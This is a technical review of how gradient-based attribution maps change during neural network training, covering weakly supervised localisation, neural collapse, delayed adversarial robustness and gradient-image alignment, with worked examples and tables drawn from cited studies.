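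Attribution measures reliance only indirectly, so reliance itself may not have peaked at epoch 3. In the image experiments of *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, most attribution methods failed to track a network's growing use of a planted feature. A more direct test would put the wrong extra token in front of validation sentences at each checkpoint and count how many predictions change.

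### Evidence from longer training runs

Two studies outside classification offer some support for early settling. *High-Fidelity Video Quality Assessment with VQA-Specific Saliency* (Gedik, Gupta and Bovik, 2026) trained a network to predict how people rate video quality. A small module inside the network scores each region, and the network gives high-scoring regions more weight. The rank correlation between predictions and human ratings was 0.891 early in full fine-tuning, 0.900 midway and 0.903 at the end. The saliency maps changed little after the midpoint, while the predictions still improved very slightly.

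Gedik and colleagues base this on example pictures and do not measure the change. Their maps are also part of the network's computation, whereas attribution maps are calculated afterwards. If their cosine learning-rate schedule ran once over all 12 epochs and the midpoint was epoch 8, only about 6% of the summed learning rate remained after that point, so large changes were unlikely anyway.

The other study, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), gives numbers for a network that predicts the activity of 36 cells in a mouse retina from a film shown to the retina. At seven checkpoints, it compares two kinds of explanation with their final form. The receptive field is the gradient of a cell's predicted firing rate with respect to the film, which makes it the counterpart of a plain-gradient map. The path map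 shows how much each of 256 routes through the network contributes to the prediction. Fit is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

| Epoch | Fit, as a share of its final value | Similarity of path maps to final form | Similarity of receptive fields to final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 61% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the path results are stable once the model fits the data, which is a reasonable reading of 0.97. The receptive fields were less stable. Their similarity of 0.90 is the cosine of the angle between two maps, which corresponds to about 26 degrees. The input gradients therefore still differed noticeably from their final values when only 2% of the fit was missing. Some of that difference may be random variation between checkpoints, but it does not suggest that gradients settle before the fit does.

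The two kinds of explanation differ greatly in detail. A path map has 256 entries, whereas the network's input has 300,000 values (30 frames of 100 by 100 pixels). A coarse description of what a network does may well settle before a fine one. If so, when an explanation settles depends on how detailed it is, and a ranking of a few dozen words could be stable while a pixel map is still changing.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes instructions that the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think failed to follow at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, and computes attributions for the same failures at later checkpoints. The largest change came by step 2,000, but the attributions had not yet settled, because their scores dropped notably again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Reinforcement learning then changed them less. The first change may be so large partly because the cases were chosen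 as failures at step 1,000, and the next checkpoint was the model's first opportunity to get some of them right.

The explanations for a small network trained from random weights took longer to settle than those for the fine-tuned language models appeared to. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. Each curve is represented by a list of 1,229 numbers, one for each prime below 10,000. Howard, Qi and Silva made a map for each class by averaging the input gradients over the test curves assigned to it, then rescaled the map so that growing logits could not affect it. After one epoch the map was noise. By epoch 4 it was smooth, with a pattern spread over the primes below about 4,000, and by epoch 7 of 10 it was sharply concentrated on the small primes, where the classes differ most.

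Explanation quality clearly improved between epochs 4 and 7, but accuracy may still have been rising then. Howard and colleagues report a final test accuracy of 99.88% but no accuracy for individual epochs. The experiment runs on an ordinary laptop, so accuracy at each epoch would be easy to measure.

In one case the explanation clearly settled late. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) explains a network's output as a weighted combination of example cases, and fits a new combination at each checkpoint. Over 2,000 epochs, the combination could reproduce the network's scores accurately before the list of the 30 most heavily weighted cases had settled. At epoch 500, the list shared roughly 21 cases with the final list, and at epoch 1,000 it shared roughly 25. Several combinations may reproduce the same scores about equally well, in which case the list can keep changing without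 any important change in the network. An explanation can be accurate long before it is stable. Dhayalkar's shortcut runs suggest that an explanation can also be stable while pointing to the wrong evidence.

Late changes in a network's features can also accompany overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studies image classifiers trained on pictures altered to mislead them. Early on, the networks learned features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. The overlap between the features used for different classes was greatest at epoch 110 and then gradually disappeared as the networks began to overfit.

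## The view that explanation maps get worse with longer training

Most of the evidence that explanation maps get worse with longer training comes from weakly supervised object localisation. In this task, a network trained only on class labels, such as "sparrow", has to show where the object is. Researchers turn the network's internal activity into a map and score it against boxes or masks that people have drawn around whole objects. Several groups have reported that the maps match the objects best early in training, when the network still classifies poorly.

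### How a classifier produces a box

The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The classifier computes a score $f_c(i,j)$ for class $c$ at each position of a coarse grid with height $H$ and width $W$, often 14 by 14 or 28 by 28. The logit is the average of these scores:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_c(i,j)$$

The map is the grid of scores, enlarged to the size of the picture.

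Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, introduced two ways to score such maps. MaxBoxAcc is for datasets with boxes:

1. Rescale each map so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the positions with values of at least $\tau$, a threshold.
3. Draw the tightest box around the largest connected patch.
4. Count a success if the intersection over union (IoU) with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5.
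5. Report the share of successes at the value of $\tau$ that works best for the dataset.

For datasets with masks, PxAP is the area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold varies. Precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map selects. Both scores use the map for the correct class even if the network predicts another, so a network can classify badly and still localise well.

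Recent papers still use these scores. *TeD-Loc* (2025) reports MaxBoxAcc, and *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses a later version that averages over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

### Evidence for an early peak

Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five extensions of it on three network designs and three datasets: CUB (200 species of bird), ImageNet, and OpenImages (everyday objects in 100 classes). They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for another 50 epochs on CUB, or 10 on either of the other two. For each network, they kept the checkpoint that localised objects best on a small set of annotated pictures.

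Many of these checkpoints classified poorly. On CUB, their accuracy ranged from 26.8% to 74.5%, and was lowest for plain CAM on a VGG network. Choe and colleagues explain that localisation was often best at early epochs, before the classifiers were sufficiently trained. However, they also chose the learning rate that gave the best localisation score, from between 0.00001 and 1. A very low rate can leave a network poorly trained even at the last epoch, so low accuracy doesn't always mean an early checkpoint.

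Their learning curves support a weaker claim. In most cases localisation improved as training went on, and only some combinations, including CAM on OpenImages, peaked early. In a note added after the paper's acceptance, they attribute the early peaks to noise and recommend using the final checkpoint.

Noise could easily produce early peaks. The learning rate starts high and, on CUB, drops to a tenth of its previous value every 15 epochs. If the score fluctuated by three points either way during the first 15 epochs and by half a point afterwards, the highest value would almost always come early, even if the average never changed.

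For OpenImages, Choe and colleagues report PxAP both for the checkpoints that localised best on the annotated pictures and for the final ones. These are averages over the three network designs, on separate test pictures:

| Method | What it adds to CAM | Best-localisation checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Nothing | 59.1 | 60.0 | +0.9 |
| HaS | Hides random patches of the picture | 57.8 | 57.4 | −0.4 |
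| ACoL | Erases the most active region, so that a second classifier must use the rest | 58.4 | 56.3 | −2.1 |
| SPG | Trains extra branches on masks made from the network's own activity | 58.6 | 59.1 | +0.5 |
| ADL | Sometimes drops the most active region | 58.2 | 56.9 | −1.3 |
| CutMix | Pastes in patches from other pictures | 59.5 | 59.4 | −0.1 |

The final checkpoints were worse by 0.4 points on average, so if longer training harms these maps, the average effect here is small. CAM did better at the final checkpoint, even though Choe and colleagues single it out for its early peak on this dataset.

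Sohn, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Attention for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, also observed that most methods localised best early in training, when accuracy was still low, but they give no curves. They conclude that classification and localisation performance are not correlated, although in their final-epoch results for CUB, the rank correlation between accuracy and MaxBoxAcc across the ten methods is about 0.56. On both measures, CutMix beat CAM and CAM beat ACoL. A comparison between methods can't show how one network changes over time, but it does rule out a simple trade-off in which better classifiers always localise worse.

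More recent work tends to take the early peak for granted. *PixelCAM* (Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "well-known issue of asynchronous convergence" and cites earlier papers for it.

Even a real early peak would not show that maps get worse during the accuracy plateau. Sohn and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CUB with CAM, though on a different network and larger pictures, so a network with 26.8% is far from its plateau. The maps might get worse while accuracy is still rising and then stay the same, which would fit Dhayalkar's view that explanations settle early. Choe and colleagues also left gradient-based maps out of their comparison, so their results may not apply to $\operatorname{diag}(M)$.

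### From the whole bird to its head

The usual explanation for a decline is that the network comes to rely on the most distinctive part of the object. Every picture in CUB shows a bird, so a wing helps to identify the species only if it is unusual. If two species differ only in the head, the body adds equally to both logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a high score on the body does not lower the loss. Raising the correct species' score on the head lowers the loss even when the prediction is already right.

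A map can therefore narrow even if the body's score never changes. If the head scores 2, the body 1 and the background 0, rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0. If further training raises the head's score to 10, the body's rescaled score drops to 0.1. A fixed threshold of 0.2, which the original CAM method used, would then remove the body. MaxBoxAcc can partly avoid this problem because it uses the best threshold, which could be 0.05 here. MaxBoxAcc falls only if the body becomes harder to separate from the background, which can happen in real pictures because background scores are rarely all zero.

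The effect on IoU can be large. Suppose an object has 100 pixels, 30 of them in its head. A broad map covers 80 of the object's pixels, including the whole head, plus 20 background pixels. A narrow map covers exactly the head.

| Map | Precision | Recall | IoU with the whole object | IoU with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/120 = 0.67 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
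| Narrow | 30/30 = 1.00 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 30/30 = 1.00 |

The broad map succeeds at a required IoU of 0.5 and the narrow one fails, but the narrow map is more faithful if the network uses only the head. The same narrowing would raise scores on a benchmark such as XAI-TRIS, whose masks mark only the signal pixels, and lower them when the mask outlines the whole bird. Katakam's late improvement and the decline in object localisation could therefore come from the same kind of change.

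Shaharabany and Wolf (2021), in *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization*, designed a method around this narrowing. They first train a classifier $f$ and freeze its weights. They then train a second network, $g$, to produce a mask for each picture $I$ by minimising

$$D\big(f(I),\, f(I \odot g(I))\big) + \lambda R\big(g(I)\big)$$

The first term measures how much the classifier's output changes when the mask dims parts of the picture, and the second penalises large masks. After one epoch, the mask roughly covers the bird. A few epochs later it follows the bird's outline well, and with more training it shrinks to a few distinctive parts.

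They stop before that happens. At each epoch, they compute the share of the mask's weight that lies inside the predicted box. The box surrounds only the largest patch, so this share falls when the mask breaks into pieces. They keep the epoch with the highest average share, a rule that needs no human-drawn boxes. The full method located 82.85% of the birds in CUB, but the paper's ablations vary the loss and not the stopping epoch, so it is unclear how much early stopping contributed.

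The classifier is fixed in this experiment, so the narrowing comes from $g$, which gradually finds smaller masks that preserve the classifier's output. Shaharabany and Wolf keep the earlier mask because they want an outline of the bird, but the later one might be better for showing which pixels the classifier needs.

Fine-tuned networks seem to specialise in the labels they learn from. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks models that process both pictures and text. Performance peaked before the checkpoint selected for deployment in 65 of 72 cases on tests that used a different system of labels, compared with 11 of 24 on the target task. The study doesn't test explanation maps, but it suggests that fine-tuning can weaken knowledge that the training labels don't require. A network trained to tell sparrows apart may likewise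 lose some of its response to features that all birds share.

### Whether the explanation or only the score gets worse

One reply to the localisation findings is that the score declines but the explanations do not get worse. The score compares the map with the whole object, and a network can classify a picture without using the whole object. Choe and colleagues supply a theoretical argument for this reply. They show that a map can fail to outline a duck even if it gives each patch the correct probability of belonging to a picture of a duck. For example, if the probability is 0.6 for water and 0.5 for the duck's feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Further training could therefore bring a network closer to the correct probabilities and still lower its localisation score.

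A high score early in training may also mean little. Choe and colleagues tested a map that was a blob in the centre of every picture. Because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, it scored 59.7% on CUB, compared with an average of 68.8% for CAM. A vague early map could benefit in the same way, as AGOP-Global may have on CLEVR-XAI.

The reply depends on the late map correctly marking the part the network uses. An experimenter could test this at each checkpoint by covering the head in some pictures and the body in others, then measuring how far the logit falls. If covering the body still lowers the logit a lot but the map marks only the head, the explanation itself has got worse. Choe and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues report localisation scores and accuracy, which can't show whether the map marks the right part.

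Reporting precision and recall separately would also help. A map that shrinks to cover only the head loses recall but keeps its precision, whereas one that drifts onto the background loses precision. The drifting map might still be faithful to the network, as in the boat example, but the network would then be less trustworthy.

The reply also doesn't help people who need the outline. Guichemerre and colleagues work with microscope images of tissue, where a pathologist may want to see the full extent of a tumour. A map that marks only the most distinctive 30% of it would be inadequate, however faithful the map was. They therefore train a second classifier, which labels each pixel as tumour or background, together with the image classifier. On a set of colon images, this raised PxAP from 76.8 to 86.6 for one method, while the image classifier's accuracy was 100% with and without it. But the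 new map shows the output of the pixel classifier, so although it outlines the tumour better, it doesn't necessarily explain the diagnosis better.

### When the network loses useful evidence

The reply fails if a map narrows because the network has stopped using evidence it needs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* describes such a case, in which features shared between classes faded after epoch 110. Adversarial training alters each training picture to raise the loss as much as possible, within a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel, and trains the network on the result. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures the network still classifies correctly after they are altered in this way.

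To measure shared features without a mask, the study multiplies each feature in the last layer by its weight for a class and averages the results over attacked test pictures of that class. The cosine similarity between two classes' averages shows how much the classes rely on the same features. The overlap score is the sum of the positive similarities, so with ten classes and 90 ordered pairs its maximum is 90.

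| Limit $\epsilon$ | Overlap, most robust checkpoint | Overlap, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The overlap and robust accuracy both fell the most at the lowest of these limits. At a much lower limit of 2/255, the overlap hardly changed and the networks overfitted less. Softer training labels, taken from another network's output probabilities, also largely prevented both declines.

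Grad-CAM maps for selected pictures also narrowed. On a picture of a car, the map from the most robust checkpoint covered the whole car, but the map from the last checkpoint covered only the roof. The last checkpoint also misclassified the car under attack. The researchers selected pictures that only the earlier checkpoint got right, and they acknowledge that the features are less clear in other pictures.

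They suggest that the network drops shared features because of the way the loss treats them. Wheels are evidence for a car, but they also raise the logit for a lorry, which adds to the loss on a picture of a car. A simplified model with three classes illustrates this. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight $w_1$, and each pair of classes shares one, with weight $w_2$. The features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. For $\epsilon$ below $\mu/2$, adversarial training gives

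$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a limit of 0.1 gives weights of 0.80 and 0.52. A limit of 0.4 gives 0.20 and 0, so the network ignores the shared features. Yet the researchers prove that raising $w_2$, up to the value of $w_1$, makes the network more likely to withstand an attack. Minimising the training loss can therefore lead the network to drop useful evidence. The model describes only the end of training, so it does not explain why the network starts dropping shared features when it does.

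The timing of the peak may depend partly on the learning rate schedule. The researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 100, and robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

An engineer who tracked robust accuracy would notice this decline, because robust accuracy peaked at almost the same time as the overlap. The researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary training, where the overlap was much lower and hardly changed between epochs 150 and 200.

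## What still changes in a network once its accuracy is flat

After accuracy levels off, an attribution map can improve only if the network keeps changing in a way that affects some pixels' scores more than others. Three late processes could do this: logits keep growing, the activations in the last layer settle into a simple geometric pattern, and some networks become harder to fool with small changes to the image. Studies of these processes mostly measure weights, activations or robustness, so the effects on attribution maps have to be derived mathematically.

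### Growing logits

Larger logits keep lowering the training loss, so suppose that further training multiplies every logit by the same positive number $s$. The gradient of the logit $f_c$ with respect to pixel $x_j$ grows by the same factor:

$$\frac{\partial (s f_c)}{\partial x_j} = s\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_j}$$

Every pixel's score grows equally, so the ranking stays the same. Writing $g_j$ for the original gradient at pixel $j$ and dividing each score by the total removes $s$ altogether:

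$$\frac{|s\,g_j|}{\sum_i |s\,g_i|} = \frac{|g_j|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

The same holds for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients, and for $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, whose entries all grow by a factor of $s^2$. Explanation drift would not change either.

The factor has to be the same for every image, though, or the relative sizes of the entries in $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ can change. For example, two images with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give a diagonal of $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the second image's gradient doubles, each image's own map looks the same, but the diagonal becomes $(0.5, 2)$, with 80% of the total on the second pixel. Katakam's AGOP-Global map could therefore change late in training just because the logits grew faster for some images than for others.

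For a single image, the map changes only if the gradient changes direction. Soudry and colleagues worked out how fast the direction settles in a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, when a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The examples nearest the boundary determine $\hat{w}$, because an example with a large logit contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the loss.

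The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. The gradient of a linear classifier's output with respect to its input is $w$, so its normalised saliency map converges just as slowly.

Suppose, for example, that two pixels always carry exactly the same signal, and that the classifier happens to start with a weight on the first pixel that is 4 higher than the weight on the second. Each training step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference of 4 never changes. If the weights add up to $\log t$ and the loss is $e^{-\log t}$, training goes like this:

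| Steps | Training loss | Weights | First pixel's share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.45 and 1.45 | 79.0% |
| 7,000 | 0.00014 | 6.43 and 2.43 | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6.61 and 2.61 | 71.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 8.91 and 4.91 | 64.5% |

The classifier makes no mistakes at any of these points, yet its map moves towards an even split. The change is faithful, because the classifier comes to use both pixels more equally. A localisation score that requires both pixels to pass a threshold could improve too. This is one way Katakam's claim could be true.

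The change is also very slow. At 100 steps per epoch, steps 7,000 to 10,000 would be the last 30 epochs of a 100-epoch run, and the share changes by less than one percentage point over those epochs. A falling learning rate would make the change even smaller.

As the margin grows, the network also need not rely more on the pixels in a mask. On XAI-TRIS images with correlated backgrounds, the widest margin may depend on suppressor pixels, which lie outside the mask. The optimiser also matters, as Soudry and colleagues show with a small dataset on which Adam, the optimiser Katakam used, does not reach the max-margin direction that gradient descent finds.

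The theorem covers few deep networks, but these include networks in which only the last layer is still learning, from fixed activations. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the length of the last layer's weight vector grew from 20.3 at epoch 400 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000, while validation error barely changed. Only a change in the vector's direction could alter the ranking of pixels, and the size of that change cannot be inferred from the length.

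### Neural collapse

Some of the late change in the last layer follows a regular pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that keep training after they first classify every training image correctly. They call this period the terminal phase. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* summarises the four changes they observed, which together make up neural collapse:

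- The last-layer activations for images of the same class shrink towards their average, so the network represents every training picture of a cat almost identically.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
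- The network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) quotes Papyan and colleagues as saying that collapse brings "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". The fourth property makes the network's last step easy to describe. A rule that picks the nearest class average is easier to understand than one that compares ten arbitrary weighted sums.

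An attribution map depends on the earlier layers too. If $h(x)$ stands for the last-layer activations and $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$, the input gradient of the logit is

$$\nabla f_c(x) = J_h(x)^\top w_c$$

where $J_h(x)$ holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. Collapse describes $w_c$ and the values of $h$ at the training images. It leaves the derivatives of $h$ open, and these determine which pixels the map marks.

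Two networks can both collapse completely and still have maps that mark different pixels. Suppose the left and right pixels are both 1 in every training image of a cat and both −1 in every training image of a dog. One network uses only the left pixel as its activation, and the other uses only the right. Each network then has identical activations for all cats and identical activations for all dogs, but its map marks the pixel it uses. Similarly, a network that recognises boats by the water could collapse as fully as one that recognises them by the hull.

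Neural collapse could still sharpen an explanation map. A network that stops responding to differences between pictures of the same class may also become less sensitive to background pixels that vary between those pictures, which would be a real change in what the network uses.

Neural collapse may not extend to images the network has not trained on, which are the ones people usually want explained. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* confirms the original finding on training data but shows that collapse fails on test data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspections of deep networks' feature layers do not support the neural collapse hypothesis at all.

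The terminal phase is also distinct from the accuracy plateau. In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, validation error at epoch 400 was already within 0.2 percentage points of its final value, but the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images, about 35 of 50,000. Katakam's network has only 234 weights and may never have reached zero training error. If it didn't, its plateau was entirely outside the terminal phase.

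In grokking, a network classifies its training examples perfectly long before its test accuracy rises. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that researchers have mostly seen this on small algorithmic datasets, such as tables of modular arithmetic. If an explanation map improved after training accuracy reached 100% in such a run, it might simply be improving along with test accuracy.

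One proposed cause of neural collapse is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). If this is right, collapse is more closely connected to input gradients than its four properties suggest.

### Robustness that arrives late

A counterpart to grokking also occurs when test accuracy is already flat. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks for far longer than usual and repeatedly attacked them with altered test images. They altered the images using projected gradient descent, which raises the loss in small steps, and tried limits from 0.03 to 0.20 on the change to each pixel.

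A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial attacks after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it classified adversarially altered images almost as accurately as ordinary ones. With 64 images per step, one of the batch sizes tested, 200,000 steps would be about 256 epochs. This effect, called delayed robustness, also appeared in smaller image classifiers and in a language model trained on Shakespeare.

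Their explanation bears directly on gradient maps. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two states, the whole network is a linear function of the picture. The space of possible pictures therefore divides into regions, and within a region $\omega$ the logits are

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega$$

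Each row of $A_\omega$ is the input gradient of one logit, so any two pictures in the same region have exactly the same plain-gradient map for a given class. A small change that moves a picture across a region boundary can change its map abruptly, even though the picture looks the same.

Humayun and colleagues estimate how crowded these boundaries are around a picture. They move the picture a short distance (0.005 in most experiments) back and forth along 25 random perpendicular directions and count the units that switch. This count, which they call local complexity, usually falls at first, rises while the network fits its training data, and then falls again. During this second fall, the boundaries move away from the pictures and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

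Late in one training run on handwritten digits, two patches of input space near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two patches of the same size farther from the boundary contained 32,018 and 33,273.

Once the boundaries have moved away, a picture keeps the same gradient over a larger neighbourhood, so its plain-gradient map should change less when a little noise is added. If all the noisy copies that SmoothGrad uses fall in the same region, the SmoothGrad map and the plain-gradient map are identical. A researcher could check this by computing both maps throughout the plateau. If the plain-gradient map improves to match the SmoothGrad map while the SmoothGrad map stays the same, the improvement comes from steadier gradients.

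Like a low explanation drift, though, steady gradients can point to the wrong pixels.

Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread across a batch of images, removed or greatly delayed the late robustness. Humayun and colleagues explain that batch normalisation keeps region boundaries close to the training data. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising and the boundaries showed no sign of moving away from the data. Standard versions of ResNet-18 include these layers, so delayed robustness may not be very relevant to the kind of network Katakam used on CLEVR-XAI.

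Humayun and colleagues sped up the movement of the boundaries with larger batches, wider networks or more training data, and slowed it with randomly labelled data. They do not know why the boundaries move so late, and they do not explore whether the movement is connected to neural collapse.

### Checking the late gains in robustness

A network can appear robust merely because its gradients are a poor guide to the input changes that would fool it, a problem called gradient masking. This is a reasonable worry late in training, because the loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident, leaving a gradient-based attack with little information about how to change the input.

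Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the experiments with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of the four, which they ran on the image networks, tries random changes and needs no gradients. Robustness still rose late in training across several network designs, including a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation.

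However, their image experiments with ResNet-18 and vision transformers allowed changes of only 0.0025 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. This limit is also a twelfth of the smallest one Humayun and colleagues tried. The follow-up therefore makes it less likely that the late robustness is an illusion, but it does not confirm the much larger gains in the original ResNet-18 experiment.

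Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the movement of the boundaries to massive activations, a handful of values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest. A unit switches where $w^\top h + b = 0$, with $h$ now standing for the activations that enter its layer. The distance from there to the switching point is

$$\frac{|w^\top h + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

One very large entry in $h$ can make this distance large for every unit in the layer if no unit's weights cancel it out.

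Setting the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations changed both figures only slightly. But zeroing the largest activations also reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the network.

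They found less of a delay in the Pythia language models, where robustness rose relatively early in training, and they suggest that the much larger training dataset is the reason. If they are right, networks trained on a lot of data may change less in this way late in training, so attribution maps would benefit less from it.

### Gradients that copy the picture

Steadiness is a modest benefit, and the argument for better maps would be stronger if training made the gradients themselves look like the picture. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *GrokAlign* for ReLU-type networks. The theorem assumes that, at every training picture, the squared input gradients of all the logits add up to no more than a limit $\alpha$ and the offset $b_\omega$ is zero. Under these conditions, training loss is lowest when every logit's gradient is a multiple of the picture.

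For cross-entropy with $C$ classes, the gradients for the correct class $y$ and any other class $k$ are

$$\nabla f_y(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(C-1)}{C}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \nabla f_k(x) = -\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{C(C-1)}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The proof uses the fact that, without an offset, multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient and adding the results gives the logit. For a gradient of fixed length, this sum is largest when the gradient points in the same direction as the picture.

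A plain-gradient map at this optimum would be a copy of the picture, with each pixel's score proportional to $|x_j|$. It would look much clearer than the usual speckle, but it would show the same pattern for every class. With ten classes, the gradient for the correct class is nine times as long as each of the others, and normalising the map removes that difference. A reader could not use such maps to learn why the network chose "cat" and not "dog".

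Such a map could also score poorly when compared with a mask. In the multiplicative task of XAI-TRIS, the signal consists of pixels pulled towards zero, so a copy of the picture would give them some of the lowest scores. The map would still accurately describe the network's sensitivity to small changes.

Real networks cannot meet the theorem's conditions exactly. In the proof, each training picture gets its own best gradient, but a real network uses the same weights for every picture. Two pictures in the same linear region have the same gradients, which can be multiples of both pictures only if one picture is a scaled copy of the other. The large regions that Humayun and colleagues observed therefore limit how closely the gradients can match each picture.

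Walker and colleagues measure the match, which they call alignment, as the cosine of the angle between the picture and the centroid, which is the sum of the gradients of all the logits. This measure is undefined at the theorem's optimum for cross-entropy, because the gradients of the $C-1$ incorrect classes exactly cancel the gradient of the correct one, so the centroid is zero and has no direction. The problem does not arise for networks with a single output, or at the optimum for squared error, where only the correct class has a non-zero gradient.

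In an experiment with a single-output network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the match between the gradient map and the picture stopped improving during ordinary training. The part of the gradient that pointed along the picture kept growing, but so did the gradient as a whole. Scaling a gradient does not change its direction, so longer training can keep raising the logits without making the map look more like the picture.

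Another experiment used a convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, alignment stayed low and robustness declined as training continued. Adding a penalty on the length of the input gradients raised both. The decline in robustness contradicts the "always" in the title of Humayun and colleagues' paper, but they used more CIFAR-10 training pictures and no weight decay. In their tests on digits, more data made robustness appear earlier.

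### Robustness and faithful maps

If robustness is linked to clearer gradient maps, the late gains in robustness are relevant to image explanations. Walker and colleagues cite Etmann and colleagues (2019) and Chan and colleagues (2020) for the finding that networks whose gradients resemble the input image are robust. Those two studies compare the image only with the gradient for its own class, which is the gradient most saliency maps show.

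The link may not hold for every way of making a network robust. On handwritten digits, Walker and colleagues compared ordinary training, training with noise added to the pictures, and training with their gradient penalty. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the cosine between a picture and the gradients of its logits ranged from −0.25 to 0.28 with ordinary training, from −0.25 to 0.27 with noise, and from −0.51 to 0.48 with the penalty. They describe the noise method as adversarial training, but it is weaker than training on pictures altered to raise the loss as much as possible, so the result is little evidence about stronger forms of adversarial training.

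Even a reliable link would not establish faithfulness, because matching the picture well can conflict with accurately describing what the network uses. We can calculate this conflict in another experiment by Walker and colleagues, where each example has 40,000 inputs. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or −1, and their product is the label. The other 39,998 are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05.

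A network that computed $x_1 x_2$ and ignored the noise would have a gradient of $(x_2, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Its map would put 100% of the attribution on the two inputs that matter. The cosine between the gradient and the example, however, would be only 0.14 in size:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2 + 39{,}998 \times 0.05^2}} \approx 0.14$$

A gradient that matched the example perfectly would have a cosine of 1, but its map would put only 0.1% of the attribution on the two signal inputs because there are so many noise inputs. Each signal input would still score 20 times as high as each noise input, so the map would pass the pointing game. In this case, the network with the better explanation has much lower alignment.

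Walker and colleagues found that alignment rose as their network learned the task, then rose again when it became robust to changes in the noise inputs. Those results are compatible with the calculation, since a network can move closer to the examples while still far from a perfect match. They show why an engineer should not choose a checkpoint by alignment alone.

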